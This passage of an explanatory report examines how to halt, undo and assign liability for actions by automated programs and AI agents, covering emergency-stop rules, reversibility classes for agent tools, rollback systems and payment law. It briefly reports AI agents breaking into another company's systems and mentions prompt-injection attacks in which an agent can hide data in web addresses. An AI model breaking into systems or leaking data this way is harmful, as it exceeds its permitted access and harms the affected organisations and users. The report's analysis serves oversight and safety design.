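*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds a model, describes more fully what a stop should cover. No new tool should start, no new request should go to the model, and any helper agents should stop too. The software should also withdraw open approval requests, because someone could approve one later and restart part of the work. Checking for a stop once per step adds little overhead, but a tool can still start after the stop, so it is safer to check before every tool starts. Killing a tool that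 is already running loses its partial work. The guide recommends testing a stop at every stage of a task, and repeating the tests most prone to timing faults 30 times.

Blocking a harmful system in one place may also leave it running elsewhere. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its own systems but couldn't switch off agents whose owner it didn't know.

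### What the rules require

When Knight's system failed, American brokers with direct access to exchanges already had to limit the orders their systems sent. SEC Rule 15c3-5, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires controls reasonably designed to reject erroneous orders and any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold. With a few exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The broker's chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

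Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, which certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The firm's compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, still lists unreasonable capital thresholds among firms' failings. Some firms let an exchange set the thresholds for them.

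EU law requires trading firms to have an emergency stop. Under Article 12 of a 2017 regulation, reproduced in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order, which allows it to stop one faulty program and leave the others running. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, explains that a single decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all its orders or any subset, though the firm does not need one button for everything.

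Exchanges need a kill function too. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires them to cancel a member firm's orders on request if the firm is technically unable to do so, which helps when the firm's own controls have failed. Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have undone Knight's four million completed trades. It also doesn't prevent a faulty program from sending new orders, so the firm has to halt the program as well.

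The EU's AI Act extends the idea beyond finance. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can use a "stop" button or similar procedure to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*).

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. An amendment published in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing the technical standards.

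Perez criticises the AI Act for leaving open who may stop a system, when they may do it and what counts as a safe state. Of the 40 laws and other instruments on AI Perez surveyed, only seven contained binding requirements to stop. What counts as a safe state depends on what the system does. A trading program is reasonably safe once it stops sending orders, but a benefits program that stops sending payments leaves families without money.

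### When people depend on the decisions

Halting the benefits program saves claimants $20,000 a day but delays 9,900 correct decisions. It therefore does more harm than good if a day's delay costs the people waiting more than about $2 each. Someone who has to borrow money for food could easily lose that much.

Longer halts are harder to justify because total waiting time grows faster than the losses prevented. If the office halts the program for three days and then clears the backlog at once, first-day applicants wait three days, second-day applicants two, and third-day applicants one. The halt prevents $60,000 in losses but causes 6 × 9,900 = 59,400 days of waiting, so the break-even cost of a day's delay falls to about $1. For a ten-day halt, it falls to 37 cents. A real office would take longer to clear the backlog, which would lower both figures.

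A fallback lets the office stop the wrong decisions without making everyone wait. If the office knows that four-weekly pay is causing the errors, it can send those 100 claims a day to clerks and let the program decide the rest. At 20 minutes a claim, this would take four or five clerks.

If nobody knows the cause yet, the office can let the program keep approving claims but hold back its refusals and cuts. People who already receive benefits would keep their existing payments until someone had checked their cases. New claimants would gain little, because they get no money whether the office refuses their claims or holds them.

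The office could make provisional payments to new claimants. Suppose 2,000 of the day's decisions are refusals, 100 of them wrong. Giving each of the 2,000 people $50 would cost $100,000 a day, and $95,000 would go to people who weren't entitled to it. That may be worth paying for a day or two, or for a small group in urgent need, but not for months. Holding back refusals wouldn't help if the fault was in the approvals and the program was paying people too much.

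An office that plans to fall back on clerks needs to keep enough of them and give them regular practice. If it dismissed its clerks when it bought the program, it may have nobody to take over. Its managers would then have a strong reason to leave a faulty program running while they looked for the cause, and the program could harm claimants for years, as Robodebt did.

### Starting again

The office also needs to decide in advance what would justify a restart. After a threshold halt with no obvious cause, it can check another 200 decisions from the same day. At the normal error rate, this second sample will contain five or more errors only about 5% of the time, compared with 97% if the error rate has risen to 5%. Fewer than five errors would therefore be good evidence of a false alarm, and the program could restart within hours.

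If the fault is real, the office should find the cause, correct the program, rerun the cases it got wrong, and give it a small share of claims before it takes over the rest. Anthropic restored access to its two models in a similar way in June 2026. It first trained a classifier to block the safeguard bypass method that had prompted the government's order, then reopened access in stages until 1 July. Perez found that AI-stop provisions almost entirely neglect how a stopped system should return to use.

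A repair can also be too narrow. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a test-data check to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, and one of them, SMARS, failed ten months later.

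## Undoing actions in software

Stopping a faulty program prevents further wrong decisions, but those it has already made stay in force until somebody reverses them. Software can make reversal very easy. If the benefits office keeps a copy of its records from the night before, it can undo a day's faulty changes with one command. But that command would also erase the new addresses that claimants reported during the day, and it would not bring back refusal letters already in the post.

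### Saved copies, delays and transactions

The simplest way to make a change reversible is to save a copy first. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a system built at Amazon that does this whenever an agent edits a file. At the end of each turn the system groups the saved copies, so a user can later return every edited file to its state at an earlier turn. The researchers wrote a computer-checked proof that a restored file matches the one the agent replaced, assuming the storage returns exactly what the system saved. The system eventually deletes old copies, so users have a limited time to restore them.

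With version control, someone can remove one bad change made last Tuesday and keep everything since, whereas restoring a backup from last Monday would lose all the work done after it. Most programmers use Git, which stores a project's history as a chain of saved changes called commits.

Delaying an action, as Railway does with deletions, leaves nothing to restore if someone cancels in time.

A database transaction prevents a change from being left half finished. Suppose the benefits office moves a claimant to a different benefit by ending one payment and starting another. If the program crashes between the two steps, the claimant gets nothing. If both steps are in one transaction, neither becomes final until the program commits them together, and a crash before then cancels both.

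Once a transaction has committed, the database can no longer roll it back. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a tool that lets agents update a database and found that it committed each update before replying. An agent that saw a mistake in the reply and sent the rollback command would therefore be too late.

### Sagas

Transactions are harder to arrange between separate organisations. In a two-phase commit, a coordinator checks that every participant can complete its part before instructing any of them to go ahead. An airline and a hotel would have to hold a seat and a room while they waited for that instruction, and could be unable to release them if the coordinator crashed.

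In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called a saga. Each step takes effect immediately, but the designer pairs it with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to an AI system that books a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. It books a flight (T₁), a Berlin hotel (T₂) and a train to Cologne (T₃), and then finds that it can't get a hotel room in Cologne. With C for each cancellation, the sequence is:

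T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

The software cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. It works backwards because later steps often depend on earlier ones, as the hotel dates depend on the flight.

The traveller ends up with no bookings but may owe cancellation fees, so a saga compensates for the steps without fully restoring the earlier situation. Other people can also see the intermediate steps, so the hotel may have turned another guest away while the software held the Berlin room.

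A saga also depends on an accurate record of which steps succeeded. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents recover from faults, gives the example of a payment service whose reply is lost after it charges a card. The agent sees only a timeout. If it tries again, the customer may pay twice, and if it moves on, it may leave a charge that it should later cancel. A common precaution is to number each request so that the service can recognise a repeat and not charge again.

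### An agent's memory and the outside world

Rewinding an agent is much easier than undoing what it did. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes the information an agent has accumulated, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made to the world, which software can only partly reverse. When a user rewinds an agent in L3M, the agent resumes from an earlier turn and the files it edited return to their old contents, but any web requests it has made cannot be undone. L3M has a middle category, "agent-reversible", for actions where the system can restore the agent's own state but others may already have seen the effect.

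Restoring only an agent's memory can make matters worse. An agent rewound to a point before it sent an email has no record of sending it and may send it again. Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, a system that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects and uses it to restrict what a restored agent can retry.

Zhai and colleagues also prove that if a user changes the instructions halfway through, the agent must compensate for any conflicting action it can't exactly undo, however well it plans. If a conflicting action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions. The proof follows almost directly from how they define the categories, so it adds little to the definitions. Their advice is more useful. They recommend giving tools a way to reverse their actions and leaving irreversible steps until last.

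When an agent's instructions change mid-task, Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest hard-to-undo action that conflicts with the change, reverses the work from there and keeps everything before it. In 1,008 runs on tasks such as event planning, the results were about as good as those from a full restart, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. The tools were simulated and labelled with how reversible they were, so the experiment did not test whether real undo commands work.

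### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi, of the Singapore company Two Much Labs, propose labelling each tool an agent can use by what it would take to recover from a successful call. A call with several effects is classified by the least reversible one, and an unknown tool counts as irreversible until somebody classifies it.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
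| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Reading a database | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited cost | Creating a database table, which may leave a trace when deleted | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
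| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No action can recall or compensate for it | Sending confidential data to an outsider | Never act without explicit permission |

An action qualifies as R1 only if it meets three conditions:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The person or agent responsible already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help.
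- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose the benefits program enters the wrong income for a claimant. A log of the old figure meets the condition about records, but that isn't enough if only a supervisor can reopen the file. And if the housing department has already used the wrong figure to cut the claimant's rent subsidy, correcting it won't restore the subsidy.

Waghmare and Sufi's draft register of 536 tools lists 333 as having no effect, 115 as irreversible, and only 31 as exactly restorable. This is compatible with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, because the register counts each tool once, however rarely agents use it.

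Many tools already come with hints that mark them as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints for 481 tools into their classes, and for 118 of them the result differed from the class in the register. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether an agent had to ask before acting. The hints include no label for actions that can be compensated for.

### When somebody has made changes since

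Undoing an action can cause new damage if other people have kept working since. Suppose an agent edits a report, a colleague then adds a paragraph, and the user decides that the agent's edit was wrong. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing such an edit on four small text files. Each result in the table was the same for all four files.

| What the colleague changed | Put back the whole saved file | Put it back only if nobody has edited it since | Merge |
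| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Left for a person to sort out | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| The same line | Colleague's work erased | Left for a person to sort out | Left for a person to sort out |

The merge compares the file before the agent's edit, the file just after it and the current file, so it can separate the agent's changes from the colleague's. When both have changed the same line, the merge can't determine the correct text and leaves the file unchanged.

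Undoing an agent's action can erase other people's work in ways that are hard to notice. In one database test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table. The database then matched its original state, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have reported success despite the lost row. A better check also looks for work people did after the agent acted. When the agent had changed a single row, Waghmare and Sufi could safely reverse the change by first confirming that the row still held the agent's value. This method preserved edits to other rows and left the row alone if someone had since changed it.

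They also tested the soft reset, Git's documented way to undo a commit. It worked for ordinary commits. When the agent had committed during a merge, which combines two lines of work, the reset restored the files but not the markers showing that a merge was under way. A programmer who then committed again would record an ordinary change, with no link to the second line of work.

In another test, a colleague had committed after the agent did. The same command went back one commit, so it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's mistake in place. Checking who made the latest commit before running the command would prevent this.

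Even closing a browser tab was reversible only in some cases. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered an unsaved draft from a rich-text editor.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, wrote the test files themselves and ran the edits one after another. The tests therefore show how an undo can fail, but not how often it fails in practice. Still, one failure is enough to show that not every Git commit should be labelled "restorable".

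The labels are much less certain. Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and his ratings matched the draft register for only 75. He chose a more severe class for 67 and a milder one for six. Of the 31 tools that the register called exactly restorable (R1), he agreed on one. This is worrying because an agent may use R1 tools to change something and tell the user only afterwards.

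### Whether the classes reduce approvals

Sorting actions by reversibility should reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi tested this using 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on benchmark tasks such as changing flight bookings and handling shop orders. They replayed each run and counted how often the agent would have stopped to ask for approval under different policies. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted malicious instructions in what the agent read.

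| Policy | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions held, out of 29 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask before any change | 1,895 | 18 |
| Ask by reversibility class, with a check on outgoing data | 1,904 | 29 |
| Ask only about severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |

Using the classes produced nine more requests in total than asking before every change, though both policies averaged about 1.6 requests per run. This is probably because few of the recorded actions could be restored exactly. Saving copies automatically made almost no difference because only one file change in the ordinary runs qualified. A budget for compensable actions might have removed more requests, but the replay did not include one.

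The classes held 11 more attack actions, but only because they treated a web page request as a possible leak, since an agent can hide data in the address it requests. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web requests as ordinary reading, the number of attack actions held fell back to 18. Their figures also leave out 18 successful attacks that they couldn't trace to a particular action. A replay also can't show how a person would have answered, which matters because people approve many of the harmful actions they are asked about.

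### Turning reversibility into a score

Another approach gives each action a score and asks a person only when the score is low. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built a system called GuardedAct for repairing online services. A language model proposes several repairs, and a simulation estimates how far each would disrupt other services. GuardedAct then calculates its confidence that it could safely reverse the repair:

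confidence = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the estimated reach of the repair, and Bmax is the largest reach among the repairs proposed for the current incident. The ease of reversal, r, runs from 0 to 1. By default, GuardedAct carries out a repair automatically if its confidence is at least 0.6 and otherwise refers it to a person.

To find B, the system multiplies each nearby service's traffic weight by the share of simulated time the repair would disrupt it, then adds up the results. Suppose that restarting a login service would disrupt one service with a weight of 1.0 for 40% of the time, and another with a weight of 0.5 for 20% of the time:

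B = 1.0 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

Cai and colleagues give restarts an r of 0.10, because a restart is hard to take back. If the widest-reaching proposal has a B of 1.0, the restart scores:

1 − (0.5 / 1.0) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.55

A person therefore has to decide. But if the model adds a reckless proposal with a B of 5, Bmax rises to 5, the restart's score rises to 0.91, and GuardedAct restarts the service without a person's approval. The restart is no safer than before; its score rose only because it was compared with a much worse proposal.

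The formula also always gives the widest-reaching proposal a score of r, so a restart proposed on its own scores 0.10 even if it would disrupt almost nothing. Returning a service to its earlier settings has an r of 0.90 and can never score below that, so GuardedAct would do it automatically however many services it disrupted. Fixing Bmax at the most disruption the company is willing to accept would at least make scores comparable between incidents.

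The values of r are also less precise than they look. Cai and colleagues set one value for each of five types of repair, using 30 recoveries that people had labelled by hand. Each value applies in all circumstances, but in the Git tests the same undo worked in some situations and failed in others.

GuardedAct nevertheless made a language model's repairs safer and more effective in 500 trials on a test version of a social network. When the model's repairs ran unchecked, they disrupted 25.6% of the services that had been healthy. Restricting the model to the five types of repair reduced this to 14.2%, and adding the simulation and the score reduced it to 5.2%. The share of trials that ended in recovery rose from 64% without checks to 87.4% with the full system, although people had to review 35% of the repairs.

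Operators can reduce harm by raising the threshold, but their staff then have more repairs to handle. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced the harm rate from 12% to below 2% but increased the share of repairs sent to people from 5% to 80%. A company would have to find its own setting, because these results come from five types of fault in one application.

### Three systems with different kinds of undo

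SagaLLM, the system behind the travel example, keeps its record of completed steps outside the language model, because models lose track of earlier events in long tasks. In one of Chang and Geng's planning tests, friends were collecting guests for a wedding when an accident tripled travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1, working alone, sent a driver to the airport although he had already been there. Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly, though GPT-o1 also produced a workable plan. The tests covered four problems and involved no real bookings, so they show that an outside record can help with planning but do not measure how often compensation succeeds.

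Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested undo more directly. Their system repairs cloud services, and each attempt works like a transaction:

1. The system records the current state and gives the fault a severity score based on alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines.
2. An agent carries out a repair of up to 20 commands, while the system keeps a list of what each one changed.
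3. If the severity is no higher than before, the repair stands.
4. Otherwise the system reverses the changes, latest first, and the agent can try another repair.

The system rejects actions that cannot be undone or replaces them with ones that can. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, the system may move it to backup storage instead.

With GPT-4o as its model, STRATUS solved nine of 13 problems. It solved three when it could retry but not undo failed repairs, and two when it had only one attempt. The sample is small, but the gap is large and has a plausible explanation, which is that a failed repair often leaves the service in a worse state for the next attempt. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but in eight problems it took advantage of faults that disappeared when a component restarted, which may not happen with real faults.

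Chen and colleagues also prove that STRATUS never leaves a service in a worse state than it found it. The proof assumes that every undo works perfectly and that only one agent makes changes at a time, so it doesn't cover cases where an undo erases a colleague's work. It also doesn't cover harm during a repair attempt. In one of their examples, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15, and anyone using the service in the meantime would experience the disruption.

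Before an agent acts, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches for a way to reverse the action, using rules the researchers wrote about which actions can reverse others. It scores a possible way back by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80, but it does not reverse anything itself. On simulated customer-service tasks, this improved average results in eight of 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models did clearly better on airline tasks, but results on shop tasks were often worse, probably partly because POLAR blocked returns and exchanges as irreversible even though customers may legitimately ask for them.

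The airline gains may not come from POLAR's search for ways to reverse changes. When Kang and colleagues removed the rules that let it find reversals, POLAR blocked nearly every change, and the improvement was about the same. They also never carried out the reversals POLAR found, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

| System | What it can undo | When it acts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
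| SagaLLM | Steps with a prepared compensation, less any fees | After a step fails | Replanned after disruptions, with no measured success rate for reversals |
| STRATUS | Changes to cloud services | After a repair makes things worse | Solved 9 of 13 problems, compared with 3 when it retried without undo |
| POLAR | Nothing, but blocks actions with no known way back | Before the action | Better results in 8 of 18 combinations |

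Measurements like those for STRATUS are rare. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memories, permissions and other information between sessions. Only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions based on that information, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took. The survey is not exhaustive, but it searched specifically for work on rollback, so it is unlikely to have missed much of it by not looking.

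### Messages and disclosed data

An undo command cannot make a recipient forget a message or retrieve every copy of a file. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction.

Whether a second email can undo a mistaken one depends on the mistake. If the first email gave the wrong time for a meeting, a prompt correction may be enough. If it revealed a patient's diagnosis to an employer, a second email can't make the employer forget. A company can make a leaked password useless by cancelling it, but it has no equivalent remedy for a leaked diagnosis.

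Edits to shared documents fall between restorable actions and disclosures, because an edit may send a notification to everyone who follows the document. Waghmare and Sufi ignore these notifications when classifying edits. Counting every notification as a disclosure would make agents ask about many harmless edits, but if all notifications are ignored, an agent could put a confidential figure in a shared document, email it to 50 people in a notification and still count the edit as restorable.

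The better protection is to limit beforehand what an agent can send and where. L3M gives an agent network access only to approved destinations, and it cuts off the network for programs run in a container (a sealed-off environment) with access to private source code. But once a person approves a destination, the agent can send code there without further review. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could copy a secret key into a file it has permission to send, and that nobody can recall the key afterwards.

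A delay also helps if someone uses it to check output before it is sent. The benefits office could print its refusal letters in the evening and post them the next afternoon, after staff have checked a sample. If staff find the fault with four-weekly pay, they can throw away the affected letters. After the letters arrive, the office can write again to apologise, but a claimant may already have taken out a loan.

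## Reversing payments and contracts made by mistake

A mistaken payment is easier to correct than a leaked diagnosis because the recipient can return all the money. But an undo command can't force them to return it. If they refuse, the sender needs help from a payment company or a court, and both treat a mistake by someone authorized to make the payment differently from a theft.

When a thief buys a television with a stolen credit card, the cardholder has not agreed to the purchase, and US law limits the cardholder's loss to $50. If the cardholder's own assistant buys the wrong television, however, the assistant was allowed to buy, and the shop has a contract. Cancelling the sale would move the loss from the person who chose the assistant to a shop that may have done nothing wrong.

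### When a delegate's mistake binds the principal

An agent can bind the principal through either actual or apparent authority. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, apparent authority exists when something the principal has said or done leads the other side to reasonably believe that the agent has authority.

Suppose a company tells its purchasing manager not to place orders above $10,000, but doesn't tell a supplier who has filled larger orders from him before. If he orders $15,000 worth of chairs from that supplier, he has no actual authority to place the order, but the company must still pay because its past conduct led the supplier to trust him. If the supplier knew about the limit, or had good reason to suspect it, the company could refuse to pay.

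Suppose the manager stays under $10,000 but types 100 chairs when he meant 10. He had authority to order chairs, so the company has to argue that the contract was a mistake. American courts are reluctant to cancel a contract over one side's mistake, but they are more willing if the other side had reason to know about it. A supplier that had just measured the company's ten-person office might have to take the chairs back.

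Money paid by someone who didn't owe it is easier to recover. According to the Second Circuit's *In re Citibank* (2022), the recipient of a mistaken payment in New York must generally return it, unless they have relied on it so heavily that repayment would be unjust. Even so, Citibank spent two years in court in that case trying to recover its money under this rule.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

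Citibank handled payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020, it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. The easiest way to do this in its software was to enter the loan as fully repaid and direct the principal to an internal account so that it would stay in the bank.

Citibank required one person to enter the payment, a second to check it and a senior manager to give final approval. To keep the principal inside the bank, they had to enter the internal account's number in three fields, as the manual explained. All three people believed that one field was enough, so neither review caught the error. The software then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it didn't show how much. Since the interest was supposed to leave, the checker clicked "YES", and Citibank sent out $894 million of its own money along with the interest.

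The checker found the discrepancy at about nine the next morning, and Citibank began asking for the money back that afternoon. Some lenders returned a total of about $385 million, but ten investment managers, acting for 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million. Revlon was in such financial trouble that its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so returning the money meant exchanging $500 million in cash for debt worth perhaps $100 million to $150 million.

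Citibank began suing on 17 August, and the trial court quickly froze the money. On 16 February 2021, the court ruled that the lenders could keep it, according to the law firm Choate (2022). Under an exception called discharge for value, a creditor can keep a mistaken payment of a debt if it did nothing to cause the mistake and had no notice of it. Revlon owed the lenders exactly what they had received, and the judge found that they hadn't known about the mistake.

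The appeals court overturned the ruling on 8 September 2022, for two reasons. The loan was not due for another three years when Citibank paid it, so the lenders weren't yet entitled to the money. They also had inquiry notice, meaning that the circumstances should have prompted them to ask questions. The SDNY Blog, which covers New York's federal courts, points to the lack of advance notice of repayment, which the loan agreement required Revlon to give. Nine of the ten managers had also just authorised a lawsuit alleging that Revlon was insolvent. An employee at one of them, Allstate, had asked colleagues whether the payment could be a mistake, though she later testified that she had doubted the report of the payment. None of the ten contacted Citibank or Revlon to check.

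The appeals court ruled 758 days after the payment and sent the case back to the trial court. At an assumed interest rate of 3%, going without $500 million for that long would cost about $31 million, before legal fees. The delay also added risk. Revlon filed for bankruptcy while the appeal was pending, so if Citibank had lost, it might have had to seek the money from a bankrupt company.

Citibank still had advantages that most people lack. It knew who had the money, the recipients were professional investment managers, and a court froze the funds before the recipients could move them. Someone who sends $2,000 to the wrong account may have none of these advantages, and a lawsuit could easily cost more than the payment. Holding the payment overnight would have cost Citibank far less than suing, since its routine check found the error about 15 hours after the money left.

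### Errors made with a machine

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gives people a simpler way out of some mistakes. Every US state except New York has adopted the Act, as has the District of Columbia, according to the law firm Proskauer. As enacted in the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes*, the section lets an individual cancel the effect of an error made while dealing with someone else's "electronic agent", such as a shop's automated checkout. It has four conditions:

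- The system gave the individual no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
- On learning of the error, the individual promptly tells the other party about it and says that they did not intend to be bound.
- The individual takes reasonable steps to return whatever they received, or destroys it if the other party asks.
- The individual has not used it or benefited from it.

Suppose a customer wants two lamps but types 22, and the website places the order at once. If she reports the error promptly and returns the lamps unused, she can cancel. But if the site had first shown her "22 lamps, $880" and asked her to confirm, section 10 would not help her, even if she confirmed without reading.

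According to the comment reproduced in *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 24-71.3-110*, the rule is meant to encourage businesses to add such confirmation screens. The parties may not vary the rule by agreement, which the D.C. Code version states explicitly, so a shop can't avoid it by putting a waiver in its terms.

The section is harder to apply when the customer's own AI agent makes the mistake. If she asks for two lamps and her agent orders 22, she did not make the error, and the agent that did is not the shop's. Another part of the Act, reproduced by Trellis, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The shop could therefore argue that she has bought 22 lamps.

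Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) applies section 10 to AI buying agents. It recommends that providers let customers review and correct purchases before they become final. A customer who had that chance and didn't use it has arguably adopted the purchase. This reading works well if the customer mistyped her request to the provider's agent, but is harder to apply if the agent misread a correct request.

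### Stolen cards and borrowed cards

Two US federal regulations protect consumers' payments, Regulation E for debit cards and electronic bank transfers and Regulation Z for credit cards. The table draws on Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), from a US law firm, and Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), from a company that helps merchants fight payment disputes.

| What happened | What the payer can lose under these rules |
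| --- | --- |
| A stranger uses a credit card | At most $50 |
| A stranger uses a debit card or makes a bank transfer | $50 if the payer reports it within two business days, then up to $500, with no limit on later transfers if the payer misses a 60-day deadline |
| A credit card purchase does not arrive as agreed | Often nothing, because the payer can dispute the charge and the merchant usually bears the loss |
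| Someone with permission to use a debit card goes beyond it | Everything they spend until the payer tells the bank to stop them |
| A business payment or wire goes out after the bank has followed the agreed security procedure in good faith | Generally the full amount, even if nobody authorised it |

If a thief spends $300 with a debit card and the owner reports it the next day, the owner loses no more than $50. If the owner lends the card to a friend for $30 of groceries and the friend spends $300, the owner can lose all $300. Card networks protect owners against theft more than the law requires, and they offer extra rights to a chargeback, which reverses a card payment through the bank (Consumer Bankers Association, *Agentic AI Payments*, 2026).

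Lawyers disagree about whether an AI agent is like the friend. Goodwin considers it largely settled that customers, rather than banks, are responsible for what they let an agent do. The Consumer Bankers Association says only that consumers "may be liable". Lande (2026) warned in *New Reg E Liability* that AI purchases could greatly increase what banks owe under Regulation E. The uncertainty arises partly because the rule's official interpretation discusses people, such as relatives and co-workers. As of November 2026, Chargeflow had found no guidance from the regulator on AI agents.

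The law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of a consumer who asks an agent to buy a replacement filter, and the agent buys the wrong one at double the price. Under Regulation E the purchase probably counts as authorised, because the consumer gave the agent access to the money. A credit card would offer more protection if the filter didn't match the seller's description, but if the seller sent exactly what the agent ordered, the consumer's complaint is about the agent.

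### What AI agents' terms cover

According to Chargeflow, no law in force in the United States, the EU or the UK was written for purchases by AI agents. Payment networks have begun to write their own rules. Visa released a framework for such purchases on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*).

Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) describes the October edition of Visa's rules. An agent's provider must verify the cardholder's identity and get their consent before the agent stores a card or acts on instructions. The instructions must have an expiry date, the agent may buy only within the cardholder's criteria, and an order confirmation must stay available for at least 120 days. Cardholders are responsible for whatever the provider does, as if they had made the payment themselves.

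Visa's rules set out no separate procedure for disputes over agents' purchases, but a cardholder who receives the wrong item can still file an ordinary dispute. The merchant loses unless it can show that the order matched both the cardholder's instructions and the merchant's listing. If the cardholder says the purchase was fraudulent, the card's issuer usually pays when the agent used a card network's verified programme, and the merchant usually pays when the agent just typed in the card details.

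Several companies are developing signed records, often called mandates, to prove what the user agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses one mandate for the details of a purchase and another for the exact amount. If a user asks for a flight under $500, a mandate can prove the request, and a spending cap can block a $600 ticket. But neither helps with preferences the user never mentioned. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated criterion but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition.

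OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026 for some US subscribers, asks the user to approve each purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID. The approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details shown on the screen, and the wallet asks again if any of these change. Under its terms, OpenAI does not fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it. An approval proves that the user had a chance to object, but it is weaker evidence that they read the details. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, and each approval would have been recorded as consent.

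According to *The next generation of commerce*, American Express will protect eligible customers from charges related to an AI agent's error if the agent is registered and has sent the company an authenticated record of what the customer wanted. American Express announced this in April 2026 as a future benefit, and Chargeflow notes that the announcement does not cover how merchants will fare.

A user may have no such protection if the agent pays in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a system that lets agents pay this way instantly, with no right to a chargeback. An agent that picks the cheapest way to pay could therefore give up its user's protection to save a small fee.

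The EU may be the first to legislate. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. According to Chargeflow, Article 26 of the proposal would let consumers choose whether an agent asks before every purchase, before some purchases or never. An agent whose provider earns a fee for proposing a purchase would have to disclose the fee and ask for confirmation whatever the setting. Consumers would keep their usual rights even if they chose never to confirm, but the article would not specify who pays for an agent's bad choice.

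### Who should bear the loss

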